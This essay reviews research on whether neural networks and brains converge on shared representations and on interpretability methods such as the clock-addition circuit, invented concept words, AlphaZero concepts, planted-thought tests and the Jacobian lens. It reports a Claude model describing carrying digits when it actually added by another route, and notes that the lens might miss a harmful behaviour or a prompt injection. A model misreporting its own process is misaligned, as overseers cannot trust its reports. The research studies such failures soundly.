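Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they represent reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on what Jerry Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state occurs in a brain or network whenever a dog is in view, and also whenever a horse is in view in poor light. Since the state occurs equally reliably in both cases, the correlation alone doesn't establish that it means "dog" and that the horse causes a mistake. The state could instead mean "dog or badly lit horse".

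Measures of alignment have the same limitation. Two networks that both grouped badly lit horses with dogs would agree perfectly. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a system uses a state for. If the state makes a robot throw a ball, and throwing it works well with dogs and badly with horses, we have some reason to say the state is about dogs. They accept the weaker claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

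### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain the agreement between brains and artificial networks without assuming that there is a single best representation. They extend Uexküll's idea of an Umwelt from animals to networks, and say that a network's Umwelt depends on its design, training data and goals. On their account, systems represent the world alike only where these overlap. For example, bats, people and animals with whiskers may represent solid obstacles in similar ways, despite their different senses, because they all need to detect them.

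Bosch and colleagues take the Platonic hypothesis to imply that differences between systems are errors, which should shrink as the systems improve. Their own hypothesis is that many differences are useful and will last, and they support it with three kinds of evidence.

Species differ in what they can sense. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. Bogong moths have nerve cells that help them steer by the stars, and migrating birds can detect the Earth's magnetic field. These abilities are adaptations to different ways of life, and it would be odd to call them failed attempts at human vision.

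People differ from one another too. Colour-blind people can't distinguish some colours that others can, and learning to read produces a region of the brain that responds to written words. Brain scans of adults who played a lot of Pokémon as children show a similar region that responds to its characters.

Networks also differ from people in consistent ways. Most standard vision networks rely more on texture than people do, so they may classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the Platonic representation, better models should resemble brains more closely. Bosch and colleagues cite research in which better models did not always match brains more closely.

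This evidence refutes the claim that all successful systems represent everything alike, but Huh and colleagues made a narrower claim. They said that two systems cannot converge if they receive fundamentally different information, and that it may be impossible to describe an eclipse fully in words. They also limited their argument to systems that do many different tasks. They could therefore accept the mantis shrimp's receptors and the moth's compass. The evidence from networks is more of a problem for them, because vision networks and people can be shown the same pictures.

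Some of the evidence doesn't fit the Umwelt hypothesis well either. Bosch and colleagues mention that networks differ even when only their random starting numbers are different. Such networks have the same design, data and goals, so their differences can hardly be adaptations to different Umwelten and may just be accidents of training.

The most direct disagreement is about what would happen if a simple system became much more powerful. Bosch and colleagues lean towards thinking that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not represent the world as people do. That seems likely if the bee kept its eyes and its way of life. But Huh and colleagues' argument implies that if the bee also took on more and more tasks, its representations would become more like ours, and nobody has tested this.

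### A shared human source

Besides the world, the networks in these studies have human-made data in common. People wrote the text, took the photographs, usually of things that interest people, and wrote captions to say what the photographs show. Bosch and colleagues say that such networks all live in a "human-centric Umwelt". Koepke and colleagues likewise say that we should expect broad agreement from networks whose data from the internet overlap.

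A vision network and a language model may both represent bees as close to flowers because people like to photograph bees on flowers and write about them there. In that case, the two networks are no more independent than two witnesses who have read the same newspaper report, one in English and the other in French. A network trained on recordings that followed bees all day might represent them as closer to the inside of a dark hive.

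The clearest illustration is one of Huh and colleagues' own examples, in which they arranged colours by how language models represent the words for them, and separately by how often the colours occur together in photographs. Both arrangements roughly matched people's judgements of which colours are similar. But the people who wrote the text could see the colours, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. We should therefore expect this result if the networks had learned about human colour vision. If bees had written the text and built the cameras, the arrangement would presumably include ultraviolet.

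Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share much structure, but deny that this reveals a fundamental level of reality. They say it might come from the methods that turn data into numbers, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. Huh and colleagues had already acknowledged that engineers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

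Research on monkeys shows that human data cannot be the whole explanation. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Cichy and colleagues compared how human brains and a visual area of macaque brains responded to 92 pictures of objects. The pattern of similarities among responses was partly the same in both species, although macaques do not learn from captions. However, macaques are fairly closely related to us and have similar eyes, so the Umwelt hypothesis would also predict this result.

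A human source and the real world can both help explain why networks agree. If two people read the same true newspaper report, they may agree because of what happened. Photographs and text likewise contain a great deal of information about the world, though people selected it. Ramidi and Scharp mention a study in which a program predicted the words people use for a substance's smell, such as "citrus" or "woody", from its chemistry alone. It scored about 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human descriptions of smells therefore reflect real differences between molecules. It is still unclear how much of the networks' agreement would remain if people had not selected the information.

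### Tests without human data

Bosch and colleagues recommend studying other species and senses such as smell and echolocation, but they don't report any such experiment. In one possible design, a robot would visit thousands of randomly chosen places. At each one it would take a picture, then send out clicks and record the echoes, as a bat does. One network would learn from the pictures and another from the echoes, with no captions or labels. Researchers would then check whether the two networks represent the same places as most similar to each other, correcting for chance and using enough places to test fine detail.

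To measure the effect of human selection, the researchers would train a third network on photographs that people chose to take, and compare both camera networks with a language model. If the two camera networks told objects apart equally well, but the one trained on people's photographs agreed much better with the language model, human selection would explain part of the agreement in earlier studies.

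The comparison between camera and sonar would then test the other two explanations. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, the two networks should agree more as both improve. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, they should agree about things that matter to both, such as solid obstacles, but improving in other respects should not bring them closer. The researchers would have to focus on features both devices can detect, such as the size and position of trees. Otherwise, disagreement would show only that echoes carry no information about colour, which Huh and colleagues could accept.

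The effect of goals could be tested separately by training two networks on the same echoes, one to avoid trees and the other to catch insects. Both hypotheses predict that their representations would differ at first. If each network then learned the other's task and many more, Huh and colleagues would expect the differences to shrink. Bosch and colleagues would expect them to last if the networks still had different main goals.

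These experiments could not remove every human influence, because engineers would still have designed the robot and the networks. But they could vary the data, the sense and the goal one at a time. Comparing photographs with their captions changes the sense, but people still produce both.

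## Describing the inner workings of machines in human concepts

Measures of alignment show how far two systems group the same things together, but not how either system uses those groupings. Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain a network's behaviour by examining its inner states, and they must do so in human language and mathematics. If a network works very differently from a human mind, we might expect those explanations to fail. Addition is a good test because the human methods are familiar and researchers understand some networks' methods unusually well.

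### Adding on a clock face

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small neural network had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. The sums wrapped around, as they do on an ordinary clock, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. The network represented each number as an angle. To add two numbers, it in effect turned a hand through one angle and then the other, and the answer was the hour where the hand stopped.

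The network stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines angles using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It uses five angles, like the hands of five clocks running at different speeds, because neighbouring hours on a single clock are so close that a small error would give the wrong answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five speeds from the network's calculations, it could no longer add, but removing all the other speeds did no harm.

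Language models seem to do something similar with ordinary numbers. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three models represent a number as a point on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. The point's height gives the number's rough size, and its positions on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps locate the number more exactly. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, for example, a model can start at 6 on the ten-step circle and move nine steps forward to reach 5.

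In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude language models added 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other calculated its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that whether we can describe a structure inside a network depends on the concepts we bring to it. A structure that we can't describe in everyday words may be describable in technical terms. Humans can therefore describe a method even if it isn't a human one. For example, nobody learns at school to add by turning through angles, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow an explanation of how it works.

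The model's explanation of how it added was wrong. This could have happened because its training text contained many explanations of carrying and presumably none of the two routes it used. Children usually learn a method of adding together with a description of it, but nothing in the model's training required its explanations to match its calculations. The model may have interpreted the question as being about how people add, but even then its answer would not be evidence of how it added.

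People also give false accounts of their own thinking. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on "choice blindness". In a Swedish experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

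### New words for machine concepts

Researchers already had the trigonometry they needed to describe how a network adds numbers. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we often have no suitable concept and mislead ourselves by using the nearest human word. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think that whatever this unit tracks probably differs from what we call sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A new word would remind researchers to look for the differences.

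A useful word also cannot be too specific or too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, and calling something a "thing" does not distinguish it from anything else.

A language model has a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and it starts from these lists when it processes a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues used this to teach a model a new word:

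1. They add an invented word to the vocabulary, with a list of numbers of its own.
2. They write requests that contain the word, and pair each request with a preferred response and a rejected one.
3. They adjust the new word's numbers to make the preferred responses more likely than the rejected ones, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The word comes to mean whatever best separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. The model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

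They tried this with Gemma, one of Google's models. When they asked for 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never produced a response of the required length. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a word trained on responses of the right length, Gemma succeeded much more often.

Another word meant something like "varied". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of hitting the right number was only about 20%. Someone guessing at random has a 69% chance within ten guesses. With the new word in the request, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

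These two words taught the machine a human concept, and a third was meant to teach humans one of the machine's. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a new word on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. Nobody had trained it to combine the new word with "not". On average, Gemma gave the "extremely" good responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good ones 3.2. The difference is modest, but Gemma strongly tended to give everything a 4.

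The experiment shows that an invented word can refer to a model's own standard and combine with ordinary English. But we learn what the word means by reading the responses and describing them, so we still explain most of the concept in existing words such as "effusive" and "refusal". The experiment also depends on the model handling the rest of the sentence as we would expect. Davidson similarly thought that we can identify one difference in meaning only against a background of agreement.

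Some people think new words are unnecessary because they expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow, which is roughly what Huh and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest. Hewitt and colleagues answer that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap, and that even now a meaningless change to a request can drastically alter a model's response for reasons nobody can explain. The point about superhuman abilities is plausible, but the unexplained changes are weaker evidence because they may be plain errors with no concept behind them.

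Others say that a long enough description in existing words can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This concession makes the title of their paper too strong, because if existing words can describe every machine concept, we can understand AI with our existing vocabulary, only slowly. Still, the inconvenience might be serious. Hardly anyone could do trigonometry if they had to write out the definition of a cosine each time.

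A third group would rather have a complete map of the network, or an exact account of its mechanism, than new concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped all the connections between nerve cells in a small roundworm and still don't understand how it works. They add that nobody wants an explanation at the level of atoms, so an explanation has to leave out some details. The network with the 113-hour clock supports their argument, because the description "it turns through an angle" explains what the network does while leaving out almost all of its numbers.

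### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it won against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that some general idea lay behind the move and say that people have yet to understand it.

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for such ideas in AlphaZero, a related program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Before AlphaZero moves, it compares many possible continuations. For each position in a set, the researchers paired the continuation AlphaZero preferred with one it had rated lower. They then looked for weighted sums of the numbers in the network's inner states that were consistently higher for the preferred continuations. Each such sum, called a direction, was a candidate concept.

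Many of these candidates would be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was novel, they checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

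Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that were left. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship in classical chess, blitz or women's classical chess. They attempted some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then attempted new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The study is encouraging but small. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles, and a comparison group that studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, without names for them. A chess player can learn to recognise a kind of position before anyone has named it, and a name would mainly help her discuss it with others.

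### Planted thoughts

A quicker way to learn about a model's inner workings would be to ask it. The addition case shows that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not that it always is. To test such accounts, researchers need to know independently what happened inside the model.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a Claude model could notice a thought planted in its inner state. He recorded the pattern of numbers that a word such as "bread" produced in the model and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the result to the model's inner state during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. The word did not appear in the conversation, so the model could not find the answer by reading.

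With the best settings, the most capable models he tested detected and named the planted concept in about one trial in five. They almost never claimed to detect a thought when he had planted nothing. He counted a success only if the model wrote that it had noticed something before it named the concept, because a planted pattern makes the model more likely to write the word even if it has noticed nothing, and the model could then infer the planted thought from its own text.

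This is good evidence that what a model writes about its inner state can sometimes depend on that state. It is much weaker evidence that models know how they work, because the models failed in most trials and noticing that a concept is present is very different from knowing how one adds numbers.

### States a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, asked which of its inner states a model can report. They experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

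Gurnee and colleagues' method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how small changes at each layer of a network affect its last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The state at each layer is a long list of numbers, and slightly changing one of them slightly changes the numbers at the last layer. The researchers calculated these effects for 1,000 texts, on the current word and on later ones, and averaged them to form a table for each layer. Multiplying a state by its layer's table, and then by the table the model uses to turn its last layer into words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the state generally inclines the model to use, now or later.

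The averaging matters because a state may lead to a word in one text by accident. A state that favours "spider" across many texts is more likely to be one the model could put into words if asked.

A list of words is weak evidence by itself, so the researchers also changed the model's internal states. When they gave the model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the phrase nor the answer. Replacing the part of the state associated with "spider" with the part associated with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In 50 problems with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

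They then recorded the model's whole pattern for a concept, as Lindsey had, and divided it into a part that the lens could translate into words and a remainder. The part in words accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in the pattern. When the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, replacing that small part with another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the much larger remainder.

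Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the experiment with planted thoughts, but began the model's answer for it with a claim that it had detected a planted thought. The model then named the planted concept in most trials. When they planted nothing and began the answer the same way, its most likely reply was "elephant". The experiment shows that the model could name a planted concept, but not that it could tell whether one was there.

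Models use much information that they do not hold in this form. To break lines of text at the right width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

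This may help explain why a model describes its own addition so badly. In another test, a model had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed the results of the steps (21, 42 and 49) at successively later layers. A list of words cannot show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, and the model may have no state that would let it describe how.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest of these word-related states, the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness remained fluent but became detached and mechanical. Its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. So the states help the model write about experience in general, and the result gives us no reason to think that it was reporting its own experience. The researchers take no position on whether the model has any.

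This research was inspired by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache's theory that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, through what they call a global workspace. In their invited commentary, Dehaene and colleagues see close parallels with the model, but also differences, such as its lack of a body and lasting memories of events. The same document includes a commentary by Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, who repeated some of the findings on another model.

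The lens also shows how human words can misleadingly divide up a state. About 25 words are typically active at once, whereas most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But after the model had read only the word "shark", the active words included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "submarine". Dehaene and colleagues suggest that many words may express one state of mind, and later tests found only one or two unrelated items at any layer. The figure of 25 may therefore reflect our vocabulary more than the number of things the model has in mind.

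### Checking a label

Researchers need to check whether a word, old or new, fits the machine's inner workings. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that behaviour alone cannot settle this. For example, a driver who finds her way to her children's school from an unfamiliar place may have a map, or she may just have turned right at every corner.

Yetman proposes that an inner state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it helps the system behave reliably, and the state is among the causes of that behaviour. To test whether a state carries information about a feature, researchers often train a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict the feature from the state. They keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. To test whether the state affects behaviour, they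 change the state and check whether the behaviour changes as it should if the state represents that feature.

Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first tried to read from its inner states whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or none, but simple probes failed. Nanda and colleagues then labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and simple probes succeeded. When they changed one disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's inner state, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

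"Black" and "white" were a poor fit for a network that predicts each player's move in turn, though they are natural labels for someone watching the game. The researchers needed a different human concept, one they already had words for.

Tests can also show that a promising label is wrong. Yetman describes how Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones based on a language model's inner states. The probes did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, and some did worse than chance. They had picked up something that went along with truth in the original statements, perhaps how familiar the statements sounded, so it would have been wrong to label it the model's representation of truth. A label is much more credible if it predicts results in cases other than the ones that suggested it.

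Changing a state can mislead researchers too. A network may contain two states that can each do the same job, so removing one changes nothing. Similarly, if a pan of hot fat and a lightning strike set a house on fire at the same time, preventing only one would not have saved it. A single state may also carry information about several features, in which case a change meant for one will affect the others.

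### What might escape these methods

The Jacobian lens finds only the states in a model that correspond to words, and only words that the model handles as single units. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so the same list of words might stand for a dog chasing a man or a man chasing a dog. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and these might be noise, concepts with no short name, or something that people have failed to recognise.

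The word-related states never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and other routine matters that researchers can describe by other methods. But the researchers warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without any sign of it in the lens.

Schut and colleagues' study has a similar gap, because they discarded any concept that the weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. Their results show that people can probably learn some ideas that no human player had, but we cannot tell from them how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could never learn.

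Other methods find patterns in a model first and name them afterwards, instead of starting from a list of words. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to break a language model's states down into recurring patterns. One pattern was active when a text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model's output mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and even described the model as the bridge. This strongly supports the label. But a person or another model still has to name each pattern, and may choose a familiar name that only roughly fits.

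Researchers can sometimes tell that an explanation is incomplete without knowing what is missing. They can replace part of a network with their description of it, and if the network performs just as well, the description leaves out little that matters for that task. Nanda and colleagues came close to this with a network that does addition on a 113-hour clock, but nobody has come close with a whole language model. The unexplained part may just need more work, or it may include states for which humans could never form a concept, and we can't tell which from how much is unexplained.

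People can still study a state they cannot name. Suppose a pattern appears whenever a model is about to refuse a request, and the model stops refusing when researchers remove the pattern, but no description of it has passed any test. The researchers would know what the pattern does and could use it to predict refusals, even if they never found out what it represents.
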